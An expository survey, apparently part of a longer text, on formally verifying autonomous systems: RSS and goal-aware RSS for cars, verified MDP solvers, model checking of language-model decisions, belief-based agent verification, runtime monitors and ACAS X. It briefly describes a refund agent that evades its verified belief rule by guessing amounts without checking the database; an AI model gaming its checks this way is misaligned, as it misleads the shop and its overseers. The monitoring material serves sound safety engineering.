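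A separate theorem shows that d is optimal in a narrow sense. If the cars start any closer than d, the model allows at least one run in which the rear car hits the front car, so the 56.5 m gap cannot be shortened without giving up the guarantee or changing the assumptions. For example, if the rear car could be relied on to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, a gap of 26.25 m would be enough. The theorem also does not cover whether following this particular car is a sensible way to reach the destination.

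The model leaves many choices open, so its proof applies to any controller that stays within the limits. Strauss and Mitsch demonstrated this with a deliberately extreme free-driving routine, in which the rear car always accelerates and the front car always brakes, both as hard as they can. They also derived run-time monitors from the model and gave rules for translating such controllers into Python. They proved that the translated program reaches only states that the model allows, provided that the computer's arithmetic matches exact real arithmetic. They left sideways movement, which a car needs for changing lanes, to future work.

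### A car that never pulls over

Suppose an automated car can no longer drive safely by itself and has to stop at a certain point on the hard shoulder. It is in Lane 1, the shoulder is Lane 3, and there is traffic in Lane 2. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, point out that the car can get trapped in Lane 1 if it only keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. It never finds room to merge and drives past its stopping place, and it could continue like this indefinitely without breaking an RSS rule.

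The theorem about collisions still holds for this car, just as the agent broke none of the shop's rules when it closed the case without a refund. A rule requiring the car to change lanes whenever there is room would not be enough, because the car may have to slow down or speed up well in advance to create the room.

To deal with such cases, Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, extended RSS so that its theorems also cover reaching a goal. They took the Hoare triple and added a fourth part:

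{P} α {Q} : S

This means that if P is true when the manoeuvre α begins, then α ends, Q is true when it ends, and S is true throughout. In the pull-over case, Q is the condition that the car is stopped at the chosen point on the shoulder, and S is the condition that it keeps its RSS distance from the other cars. Plain RSS supplies P, α and S, but not Q.

The statement expresses total correctness because α must end. A car that cruises in Lane 1 forever satisfies S but not the whole statement. The proofs use an invariant to show that S stays true, and a quantity that must eventually run out, such as the car's remaining speed, to show that the manoeuvre ends. Hasuo and colleagues call their system differential Floyd–Hoare logic, because it extends Hoare's rules to programs that contain differential equations.

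### Working backwards from the shoulder

An engineer who begins a proof knows Q and S but not P, the situations from which the car can still make it. The method is to divide the manoeuvre into parts and work out the starting condition of each, beginning with the last. Kobayashi and colleagues set out one such chain, in which the car merges between two cars in Lane 2:

- The last part is stopping at the target. The car cruises and then brakes at rate b, which works if the distance left is at least v²/(2b). At 20 m/s and with b = 4 m/s², that is 50 m. If 100 m are left, the car cruises for 2.5 seconds and brakes for 5.
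- Before that, the car moves from Lane 2 to the shoulder. It has to arrive there with enough distance left to stop. It may therefore start this move only if it still has that distance, is going no faster than the car ahead in Lane 2 and is far enough behind it.
- Before that, it moves from Lane 1 to Lane 2 and must end up where the move to the shoulder can begin. While it straddles the line, it keeps its distance from the cars ahead in both lanes.
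- The first part is preparation. The car accelerates, cruises or brakes until it matches the speed of the car it will follow in Lane 2, with a safe distance to that car and to the one behind.

"Far enough" here means v₁²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B), the RSS distance without the terms for reaction time. This is a rearrangement of the second part of Strauss and Mitsch's invariant. If all the cars travel at 20 m/s, the distance is 25 m, so the space between the two cars in Lane 2 must be at least 50 m.

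A rule of Hoare's logic then joins the parts. If one manoeuvre leads from P to Q and the next leads from Q to R, doing both leads from P to R, so the engineer never has to reason about the entire drive at once.

The car could also merge behind both cars, and it can prepare by braking or accelerating first. Each option has its own chain and starting condition. The finished rule requires at least one of these conditions to hold, and the proper response is to carry out a chain whose condition holds. An ordinary controller, even one based on unverified machine learning, can drive until the last option is about to disappear. Then a decision module hands the car over to a simpler controller that performs the proven manoeuvre.

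The handover has to come early enough for the car to stop in time. Kobayashi and colleagues modelled it for the last part of the manoeuvre in Event-B, a system for developing a proof in stages, and derived the switching condition while developing the proof. The simple controller takes over as soon as two more control cycles at full acceleration could leave too little room to stop. At 20 m/s, with one-second cycles and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², the car could cover 44 m in two cycles and reach 24 m/s, from which it needs another 72 m to stop. The handover must therefore happen with at least 116 m still to go, more than twice the distance the car needs to stop from 20 m/s.

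### What happened when the cars drove

Hasuo describes two experiments that compare a controller without safeguards, the same controller with plain RSS, and the same controller with goal-aware RSS.

| Controller | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Cuts in dangerously | Reaches the shoulder safely but slowly |
| Plain RSS | Never reaches the shoulder | Reaches the shoulder safely but slowly |
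| Goal-aware RSS | Brakes, merges behind the other car and reaches the shoulder | Accelerates and merges in front of the other car |

The first scenario shows the trap in practice. The second counters the worry that provably safe cars would be too cautious, since the proof allowed the car to accelerate past another vehicle where the other two controllers did not. But two scenarios cannot show how often the goal-aware rule makes a difference on real roads. The National Institute of Informatics' *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2022), which announced the work, reports that the project was a collaboration with the carmaker Mazda and that engineers can develop the rule for a complex scenario in a few weeks.

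Each kind of scenario needs its own rule. Haydon and colleagues cite a report that the CARLA driving simulator's autopilot behaved dangerously at an intersection even though an RSS library was safeguarding it. The library was essentially applying the rule for following another car. Haydon and colleagues wrote software that takes a proposed manoeuvre, in this case a right turn across oncoming traffic, and finds the condition under which it is safe. In their experiments, the resulting rule was safe and not overly cautious.

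Proving that a car will reach its goal also requires stronger assumptions about other drivers than proving that it will avoid collisions. The pull-over proof assumes that the surrounding cars keep a constant speed, while plain RSS allows the car ahead to brake or accelerate within known limits. Eberhart and colleagues therefore combined the two rules. As long as the other cars hold their speed, the car follows the goal-aware rule, and a theorem guarantees that it will reach the shoulder. If one of them changes speed, the car falls back on plain RSS, and a weaker theorem guarantees only that it will not collide. In their tests, the car stayed safe and reached the goal when that was possible.

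### Proving that a policy is the best available

Often no action guarantees the goal, so an engineer can only try to prove that the agent makes the best choice given the probabilities. The usual model for this is a Markov decision process like the one *AgentGuard* learns, with a reward added for each action in each state. A discount factor λ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy's value is the total discounted reward it earns on average.

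Suppose each attempt to pay through the shop's payment service succeeds half the time and carries a penalty of 1 for the delay. Handing the claim to a human colleague settles it, with a penalty of 3. With λ = 0.95, the value V of trying until the payment goes through satisfies V = −1 + 0.95 × 0.5 × V, which gives V = −1.905. This is higher than −3, the value of handing the claim over, so the agent should keep trying.

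For larger problems, a computer can find the best policy through value iteration. It starts with a guess for the value of each state and keeps replacing the guess with

v(s) = the largest value, over all actions, of (immediate reward + λ × expected v of the next state)

In the example, a guess of 0 turns into −1, then −1.475, then −1.701, and approaches −1.905.

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2022), in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, used the theorem prover Isabelle to prove that this procedure converges to the best value that any policy can achieve, including policies that act at random or take the entire history into account. They verified value iteration and three other algorithms for tasks without a fixed end, plus one for tasks with a fixed number of steps, and generated working programs from the verified definitions. The development is about 13,000 lines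 long. They also found that a standard textbook had overlooked a condition in its proof for one of the faster algorithms. To prove that this algorithm returns a nearly optimal policy, they had to change its last step.

The verified programs return ε-optimal policies, whose value is within ε of the best. In Foster's terms, their regret is at most ε. This is the second of the four meanings of "correct". An SMT solver, the kind of tool Agent-C uses to check tool calls, could not have proved that the programs meet this standard. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz note that such solvers cannot prove that an implementation of value iteration computes an optimal policy.

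A program keeps this guarantee only if it calculates with exact fractions, and the fractions grow longer with every round. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz therefore used a fast, unverified program for the earlier rounds and the verified one for the final round. If that final round changes every estimate by less than ε(1 − λ)/(2λ), the policy is ε-optimal, wherever the estimates came from. For ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.95, the threshold is 0.0013. In the payment example, an estimate of −1.905 would change by about 0.0001 and pass, while an estimate of −1.5 would change by 0.21 and fail.

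The tests used 47 problems from a planning competition, with a limit of four hours each. The best verified algorithm solved 27 using only exact arithmetic. The verified software solved 40 with the help of the unverified program.

These proofs assume the model's probabilities are correct. If the payment service actually succeeds only one time in five, rather than half the time as modeled, trying until it works is worth −4.17, and the agent should have handed the claim over at once. The proof would still be valid, because it shows only that the agent's choice was optimal under the model.

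The method also must store a value for every state, which limits the size of the problems it can handle. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) continues this work with an algorithm that computes an approximate solution. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz also assume that the agent always knows which state it is in, and name decisions under partial knowledge as a next step.

### Calculating the odds for a language model

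An engineer can use a model checker to find out how well a given agent will do, without proving that the agent is the best possible. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool that does this for language models. The tool needs a Markov decision process that describes the task. It turns the current state into a prompt, gets an action from the language model and looks up which states can follow. It repeats this for each of those states until no new ones appear. The resulting model covers everything that can happen when this language model makes the decisions, and the model checker Storm uses it to calculate the exact probability of any event.

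The tool treats the language model as a black box, so the model's size and architecture don't matter. But the model has to give the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt, which Gross and colleagues ensured by fixing the random seeds. It also has to decide from the current state alone, so the state would have to record the customer's confirmation, as with AgentSpec.

The tool was tested on three small tasks with five open-weight models that run on an ordinary computer. In one, an agent driving a taxi had to reach a petrol station before the tank was empty, and three of the five models were certain to run out of fuel. In a simple stock market, one model had a 15% chance of going bankrupt, three had no chance of it, and the tool timed out on the fifth after five hours. Most of the computing time was spent waiting for the models to answer. These models are far weaker than the best ones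 available in 2026, so the results illustrate the method but are little evidence of what language models can now do.

In the third task, a game called Frozen Lake, the agent starts in one corner of an icy four-by-four grid and has to reach a frisbee in the opposite corner without falling through a hole. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in the direction it chose only a third of the time. Four of the five language models had a 96% to 98% probability of falling in, while the probability for the fifth, Mistral 7B, was exactly zero. A small neural network trained on the game had an 18% probability of falling in.

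However, Mistral's map contained only four states. The shortest route to the frisbee passes through seven cells, including the first and the last, so Mistral could never get there. An agent that always answers "up" and slides back and forth along the top edge would produce the same four states and the ten transitions between them. Gross and colleagues used Storm to compute only the probability of falling in. If they had also computed the probability of reaching the frisbee, it would have been zero for Mistral as well.

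## The case for verifying the choice given the agent's beliefs

The proof that a car will reach the hard shoulder assumes that the surrounding traffic holds its speed, and the proof that a payment policy is optimal assumes the right probabilities. Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying autonomous systems* (2013), argue that engineers can keep refining the models behind such proofs but will never have a perfect one, so nobody can be certain what an autonomous system's action will bring about. They propose verifying the system's choices instead, by proving that it never chooses an option it believes will lead to something bad and that it always tries to achieve its goals as far as its knowledge and abilities allow.

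Their other argument is that people judge each other this way. On this view, someone behaves safely by taking all the available information into account and competently making the safest decision they can see. Safety arguments for aircraft usually assume, without checking, that the pilot means well, but an engineer can examine a program's intentions. If a robot causes danger, the engineer can find out whether its information was wrong or it had the right information and went ahead anyway.

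By this standard, the refund agent chose correctly when it paid $48 because a warehouse worker had scanned a parcel twice, even though the shop lost $12.

### From facts to beliefs

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) uses temporal logic to express the change, with B standing for "the agent believes that".

| | Claim about the world | Claim about the agent |
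|---|---|---|
| Safety | always (not bad) | always B (not bad) |
| Liveness | eventually good | eventually B good |

They paraphrase the new safety formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", which is slightly weaker than the formula itself. Suppose a car has no information about the gap ahead. It satisfies the paraphrase because it does not believe the gap is too short, but it fails the formula because it does not believe the gap is long enough either. For a cruise control system, Dennis and colleagues chose the property always (accelerate → B safe), which requires a positive belief.

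Fisher and colleagues add a rule about intentions, written I:

B (φ → eventually bad) → not I φ

If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ.

### How the check works

The method suits systems in which one component makes the high-level decisions and others carry them out. In an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot can fly to a destination by itself, and the decision-maker steps in only to change the destination or deal with a fault. A layer of software between them turns measurements, such as the pressure in a fuel line, into simple facts, such as "this thruster is broken".

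The decision-maker is a rational agent, which here means a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in the program's store of facts, and it may be false. A plan has a triggering event, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a list of actions. For example, if the agent has the goal of eating and believes that it has money but no food, it goes to the shop, buys food, goes home and eats.

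Dennis, Fisher and their co-workers write such agents in a language called Gwendolen and check them with AJPF, a model checker that runs the agent's actual program rather than a simplified model of it. Whenever new information could arrive, AJPF tries every combination of incoming beliefs and follows the consequences of each, so the engineer doesn't have to assume anything about how the world responds to the agent's actions.

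A later paper with the same title as the 2013 article, Dennis's *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, gives a very small example. A robot has two plans: to stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and to follow a path if it believes there is one. The property to check is that the robot tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. There are four cases:

| The robot believes there is | If the stopping plan has priority | If the path plan has priority |
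|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither plan applies | Neither plan applies |
| An obstacle | Stops | Stops |
| A path | Follows the path | Follows the path |
| An obstacle and a path | Stops | Follows the path, which breaks the rule |

A tester who tried the obstacle and the path separately would miss the mistake. Dennis reports that the method typically finds errors like this, where the programmer hasn't specified what to do when several things happen at once. The driverless taxi in *Reliable Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Alves, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) has the same structure. If no human is ready to take over, it brakes for an unavoidable obstacle and slows down on an icy road. When it meets both at once, it brakes, because that plan comes first in the program.

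### Satellites in formation

The most detailed case study by Dennis and colleagues concerns satellites that fly in formation in low Earth orbit. Each satellite is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it must handle many faults itself. It has thrusters along the x, y and z axes, each with two fuel lines, and its agent can switch lines if one ruptures.

The researchers had already tested the agent in simulation, where a "gremlin" program inserted hardware failures, and on equipment in a satellite test facility. The model checker still found situations that the agent could not handle. A thruster might report a new fault after the agent had already aborted the manoeuvre, for instance, or break again after a successful repair. The researchers added plans for these cases and proved properties such as the following:

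| Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent always gets a flight plan when it asks for one, and flight plans always work, it eventually believes it is holding its position (no thruster faults) | 33 | 10 s |
| If it always gets a flight plan, it eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken (any thruster may fail) | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
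| If flight plans always arrive and work, and switching fuel lines always repairs the x thruster, it eventually believes it is holding its position (only x may fail) | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| If all four satellites respond, the lead agent eventually believes they have formed a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| If all four respond, then whenever the lead agent believes they are in a square, it eventually believes they are in a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

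In the third property, only the x thruster may fail, because including the other two made the problem too large to check in a reasonable time. Dennis and colleagues see an advantage in having the assumptions about the world in the theorem, where a regulator can read them, instead of deep inside a simulation.

An engineer can also use such assumptions to prove outcomes from results about beliefs. In another example from Dennis and colleagues, a robot searches a three-by-three grid for an earthquake survivor. The checker showed that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. They then assumed that the robot's sensors and motors work correctly and that the survivor does not move. From these premises, an automatic prover derived that the robot will find the survivor. If the survivor can move, the proof fails, because the two might never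 be in the same square at the same time.

The cruise control example connects to an older theorem that cars do not collide if they accelerate only at a safe distance. Strauss and Mitsch checked a similar theorem in KeYmaera X. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that tries to reach the speed limit, and verified that it accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. If that belief is always true, the older theorem rules out a collision.

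### Larger systems and vGOAL

Checking every combination of beliefs quickly takes a lot of computation. The cruise control agent can receive four yes-or-no facts, which gives 16 combinations each time it acts, including four in which the driver brakes and accelerates at once. Dennis assumed that drivers never do both at once and that they accelerate only when it is safe, which cut the check of one property from 4,906 states and 32 minutes to 1,677 states and 8 minutes.

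Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, studied vehicles that automatically follow a leader driven by a human. Using the checker AJPF, they proved that a vehicle never starts to join the platoon unless it believes the leader has agreed, but checks of this kind took about 12 hours. When they added procedures for communication delays, AJPF could no longer verify any property. AJPF also cannot express deadlines, so they built a simpler model of the whole platoon by hand and used another checker, Uppaal, to prove that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds. These checks took less than three seconds. They also proved that the results about individual agents and the results about timing both hold for the complete system.

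*Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) cites a comparison in which one property took 9 hours to check in AJPF and 65 seconds in SPIN, a general-purpose model checker. In Yang and Holvoet's own language, vGOAL, an engineer specifies the agents' beliefs, goals and decision rules. Software translates the specification into a model that other fast checkers can search, and Yang and Holvoet proved that the model behaves the same way as the specification.

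One test of vGOAL used three warehouse robots that carry workpieces and have to keep their batteries charged and stay in safe locations. With one delivery per robot, the model had 1,799 states, and the entire process took less than two minutes. With three deliveries per robot, it had 45,743 states and took over seven hours, nearly all of it spent building the model. A quicker search for errors, which examines each robot alone and then all three with one delivery each, took 25 minutes for the largest case. Any error it finds is real, but finding none does not prove the full system correct.

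### Choosing the least bad option

Sometimes every available option violates some principle. For example, every site an aircraft can reach in an emergency landing may endanger something. In such cases, an engineer can't prove that the agent won't violate any principle, but may be able to prove that it won't choose a worse option over a better one.

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues proved that an agent with an ethical policy chooses the most ethical plan available, according to its beliefs. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes the method. A planner proposes several plans and lists the principles each one affects, and the agent, Ethan, ranks the plans by the principles they violate. Model checking confirmed that Ethan selects a plan that violates a principle only if all the other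 options are worse.

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's theorem also concerns the best available choice, but it requires rewards and probabilities, while here the engineer only has to supply a ranking.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a similar check on a robot that can intercept a person who is walking towards danger. The robot ranks its options by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. The checker tried all rankings of two or three options under these laws. Whenever the robot chose an option that violated the third law, every alternative violated the first or the second. Dennis and Fisher stress that this shows only that the program applies the ranking correctly, not that the ranking matches the values of the people affected.

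They illustrate the difference with a smart home that would not evacuate its residents during a fire at night. The home followed the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as a means to a good one. Its designers had assigned a value of −1 to having the lights on, because this uses electricity, and +10 to the residents' safety. The total was positive, but the residents needed the lights to see their way out. Having the lights on therefore counted as a bad consequence used as a means to their safety, so the principle forbade the evacuation.

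The program had applied the principle exactly as its designers wrote it. Dennis and Fisher conclude that engineers also need to check specific scenarios in which they know the right answer, such as "the home always evacuates if there is a fire". *Formal Raising* (2026) builds on the work on ethical plans and proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development.

### Objections

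A verified choice can still do harm if the agent's beliefs are false. Fisher and colleagues accept this and treat the accuracy of beliefs as a separate question that needs other methods. Dennis proposes a run-time monitor that compares the real environment with the assumptions of the proof. In a motorway simulation, the monitor raised a warning when the driver accelerated in a situation where, under the proof's assumptions, no driver would.

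Dividing the question this way leaves a gap, because an agent can avoid bad beliefs by not checking the facts. A refund agent that guesses the amount without opening the database never believes that it is paying the wrong sum. To rule out guessing, the shop could require the agent to believe that the customer is owed $x before it refunds $x, and let it form that belief only from the database. The proof would then cover this fault, but only because someone had anticipated it.

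Another objection is that the method needs a decision-maker whose beliefs and plans an engineer can read. Dennis and Fisher concede that formally verifying systems that learn their ethics purely from data may not currently be possible. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, recommends using explicit rules for high-level decisions and confining neural networks to tasks such as recognising objects. Where an opaque component is unavoidable, the rest of the system should contain its failures, for example through run-time checks. The drawback is that somebody has to write the rules, and some problems are hard to express as rules.

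This is a serious problem for software agents like those in *τ-bench*, in which a language model chooses the next tool call. The language model has no separate store of beliefs that a model checker could read. An engineer also can't list all its possible inputs, as Dennis did for the robot with four cases, because customers can phrase a request in countless ways.

The shop could follow Luckcuck's advice and use the language model only to translate messages into facts, such as "the customer confirmed $48". A small rational agent would then decide whether to pay. An engineer could verify that decision, but if the language model translated a hesitant reply as a yes, the agent would act on a false belief. The shop would also lose some of the flexibility that makes language models attractive for customer service.

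An engineer could instead treat the prompt as a substitute for beliefs. Gross and colleagues' tool comes close to this by prompting a language model with every state the model can reach. The tool works for small tasks and shows what the model does with the information it receives, but not why it chose a dangerous action, so the engineer still could not tell a deliberate risk from a misunderstanding.

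## The case for checking each decision as it is made

An engineer who cannot find out why a controller chose an action can still check the action itself. If a theorem establishes which actions are safe in which situations, a monitor only has to test each choice against the theorem's conditions. The choice can then come from a neural network, a language model or a person, and nobody has to prove anything about how it was made. The proof here is about what happens in the world, for example that two cars do not collide, whereas the proof behind Sankar and colleagues' monitor for tool-using agents is about the shop's rules.

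### From a theorem to a test

A proof about a model car protects a real car only as long as the real car and its surroundings behave like the model. Otherwise, as Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, put it, "all bets are off". Their method checks the fit while the system runs:

1. The engineer proves in KeYmaera X that the model never reaches an unsafe state.
2. The engineer then formulates a second claim, that some run of the model leads from one measured state to the next.
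3. The theorem prover simplifies this claim. It replaces the equations of motion with their solutions and removes every condition that always holds. It cannot prove the claim outright, because many pairs of states do not fit the model. What remains is a list of arithmetic conditions on the numbers in the two states.
4. While the system runs, a monitor inserts the measured numbers into these conditions.

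Mitsch and Platzer prove by induction that if the system starts in a state the proof covers, and every pair of successive measurements passes the monitor's test, then every measured state is safe. Each passed test means that the model could have made the same move, and the model reaches only safe states. The difficult reasoning takes place in advance, so the monitor only has to evaluate a formula.

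Monitoring the safety condition itself detects a collision only once it has happened, which is too late. Waiting for the proof's invariant to fail is also too late, because from then on the proof no longer guarantees that braking will prevent a collision.

If an engineer can read the controller's code, a proof that the code does only what the model allows can replace monitoring the controller's choices. Strauss and Mitsch gave such a proof for their Python translation. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, use the same principle to carry a safety proof over to a changed design. Nobody can prove in this way that the physical world stays within the model, because the world's exact behavior is unknown.

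### One second on the road

Strauss and Mitsch derived monitors of this kind from their two-car model. The following example shows, in simplified form, how these monitors check one step. As before, the rear car reacts within 1 second, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or harder when it has to, while the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². Both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with the rear car at position 0 m and the front car at 60 m.

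Suppose the rear car's controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². A *controller monitor* tests this proposal before the car carries it out. The 60 m gap exceeds the required 56.5 m, so the proposal passes. If the gap were 50 m, the monitor would discard it and apply the brakes.

One second later, a *model monitor* compares the new measurements with the old ones. It calculates the front car's acceleration from its change in speed and checks that this is within the model's limits and consistent with the car's new position. The table shows two possibilities.

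| | Front car brakes at 6 m/s² | Front car brakes at 10 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car after 1 s | 21 m, 22 m/s | 21 m, 22 m/s |
| Front car after 1 s | 77 m, 14 m/s | 75 m, 10 m/s |
| Model monitor | Passes | Fails: the limit is 8 m/s² |
| Rear car stops at (braking at 4 m/s²) | 81.5 m | 81.5 m |
| Front car stops at | 89.25 m (braking at 8 m/s² from now on) | 80 m (still braking at 10 m/s²) |

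If the front car brakes at 6 m/s², the safety proof applies to this second of driving. The gap is now 56 m, but the formula requires 82.75 m at the new speeds, so the controller monitor will accept only braking.

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the model monitor detects this only after it happens. By then, braking at 4 m/s² would end in a collision. Braking at 5 m/s² would still stop the rear car at 69.4 m, so the engineer should choose a fallback that brakes harder than the proof requires.

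Mitsch and Platzer's *prediction monitor* can catch such cases earlier. The engineer sets a bound on how far the real system may deviate from the model, and the monitor rejects any action that could break the invariant before the next check. If the bound allowed for braking at 10 m/s², the monitor would have rejected the original acceleration, because after one second the invariant's stopping point for the rear car could be 81.5 m, 25 cm past the front car's at 81.25 m. The monitor needs some bound because no method can guarantee anything about a system that may deviate by any amount.

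Sensors are never exact, and a monitor that required a position of exactly 21 m would trigger the fallback constantly. The engineer therefore includes measurement errors and disturbances in the model before proving it safe. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state.

A proof can also fail to apply to the real car because of the controller's software. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the chain of proofs to the executable program and tested the result on commodity robots. The proofs leave open whether the physical environment matches the model, so verified monitors check that at run time.

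### Guarding a learned controller

Engineers have long kept a trusted controller ready to take over from an untrusted one, an arrangement known as Simplex. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex monitors can serve the same purpose, but they come with a correctness proof and check the system's surroundings as well as its controls.

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, use these monitors to guard reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. At each step of their algorithm, Justified Speculative Control, the model monitor checks whether the previous step fitted the model. If it did, the program may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts; otherwise, it may choose any action.

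As long as the equations for the environment are accurate, the program never reaches an unsafe state during or after learning. The proof covers every disturbance within the model's limits, however improbable. Fulton and Platzer argue that an engineer can't ignore a disturbance with a probability of 5%, because it might happen on a long drive.

The method lifts all restrictions when the model turns out to be inaccurate, because the list of safe actions comes from that model. In a refined version, the program earns a reward for reducing the difference between the model's predictions and the measurements. In experiments, this quickly brought the program back to situations the proof covers, though no theorem guarantees this.

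An engineer can also supply several models, such as one for dry roads and one for wet roads. The car drops a model as soon as a measurement contradicts it, and takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining models. This keeps the car safe if one of the models is accurate, but the car can be very cautious until it has ruled out the others.

As with plain RSS, a learned controller that stops and never moves off again passes every test.

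### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X is a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration designed for large aircraft. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to change or maintain the rate of climb or descent, but never to turn. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

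ACAS X chooses its advisories from a table that its designers computed from a Markov decision process. A near collision carries a large penalty, and each advisory carries a small one because pilots won't accept a system that interrupts them needlessly. The system looks up the current situation, interpolating between entries, and issues the advisory with the highest score. The table is approximately optimal for the probabilities and penalties the designers chose, but an optimal advisory can still be unsafe if it trades some safety for fewer alerts.

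The table has over 29 million interpolation regions, too many to verify directly. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) instead proves where each type of advisory is safe, then compares the table with the result. The proof assumes that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed and that the pilot complies within 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity (3 seconds and a third of gravity for advisories that strengthen an earlier one).

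An advisory to climb has a lowest flight path that still counts as compliance. Every other compliant path is higher, so the advisory is safe if the intruder always stays far enough below or to the side of this lowest path. Suppose two aircraft are level with each other and closing at 800 feet per second, and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. A pilot who reacts at once but does only the minimum needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, so the aircraft must start about 5,000 feet apart. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds first, they must start about 9,000 feet apart.

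Jeannin and colleagues proved these regions correct in KeYmaera X. They then checked the table's advisory in all 648 billion situations for which it stores scores. The check took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. They counted a situation as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the test but another advisory would have passed.

The original test required an ACAS X advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. Among the 196 billion situations with no earlier advisory in force, there were about 15 billion counterexamples. Many were deliberate, because ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it later if necessary. A more lenient test accepted any advisory that a later one could still correct. It left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumptions about the pilot's delay and acceleration.

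In one case that failed the original test, an aircraft was climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards a descending intruder 4,000 feet away and 600 feet higher. If both had carried on, the aircraft would have passed about 560 feet above the intruder. The table's advisory was "do not climb", which would have put the aircraft in the intruder's way unless a later advisory corrected it. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulations and was already fixing it.

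In one case that failed even the lenient test, both aircraft were descending, with the intruder starting 300 feet above and descending at 3,000 feet per minute. The table's advisory was to maintain the descent. The strongest available descent advisory was 2,500 feet per minute, so the aircraft could not escape below the intruder, but an advisory to climb would have worked.

Not every counterexample is dangerous, because the proved conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. Jeannin and colleagues assumed exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and did not cover interpolated scores, so they call the comparison a thorough test, not a verification. But the proved regions do not depend on the table, so engineers can reuse them to check later versions of it.

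*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops the assumption that the intruder flies straight. It treats the encounter as a game between two pilots and proves that the pilot with ACAS X has a winning strategy, a way to avoid a near collision whatever the intruder does within set limits. ACAS X does not track the intruder's acceleration, so the strategy has to allow for the worst case. If the intruder can accelerate vertically at a quarter of gravity, the pilot's own aircraft must be able to accelerate at half of gravity. No strategy can guarantee escape from an intruder that is strictly more manoeuvrable than the pilot's own aircraft.

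The game-based theorem also depends more on the pilot's choices. Jeannin and colleagues proved that every way of complying with a safe advisory avoids a collision, while Cleaveland and colleagues proved only that the pilot can choose an acceleration that avoids one.

### Does every decision need its own certificate?

An engineer can require the decision-maker to supply a certificate for each decision, instead of relying on a theorem about a whole class of situations. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues for certificates on the grounds that no fixed verifier can approve every decision that complies with a policy.

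The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce it. Hasan encodes the input, the system's output and the policy as a string x, and writes P(x) for the claim that the output complies. The argument has four steps:

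1. If compliant strings make up at least a fixed share of all strings of some length, a few of them have a complexity close to that length, because there are too few short programs to print them all.
2. Suppose that, for arbitrarily large n, the verifier could prove a statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".
3. A program could then search through all proofs until it found one of these statements, and print the x in it. This program needs to contain only the verifier and the number n, so its length is a constant plus roughly log n.
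4. For large n, this is less than n, so K(x) cannot be greater than n. A sound verifier proves only true statements, so it cannot have proved this one.

If a program can decide a policy in finite time, a fixed verifier can certify every decision that complies with it, however complex, by running that program. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a given complexity, which does not follow from the theorem. The theorem is sound, but it rules out proofs that a decision complies *and* that its description cannot be compressed, and checking a refund does not require the second part. Suppose a wholesaler returns a million items whose prices are so irregular that no short program could print the list. The record is extremely complex, but a checker can add up the prices and compare the total with the refund. A verifier can also check the rule for a safe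 following distance by running a program.

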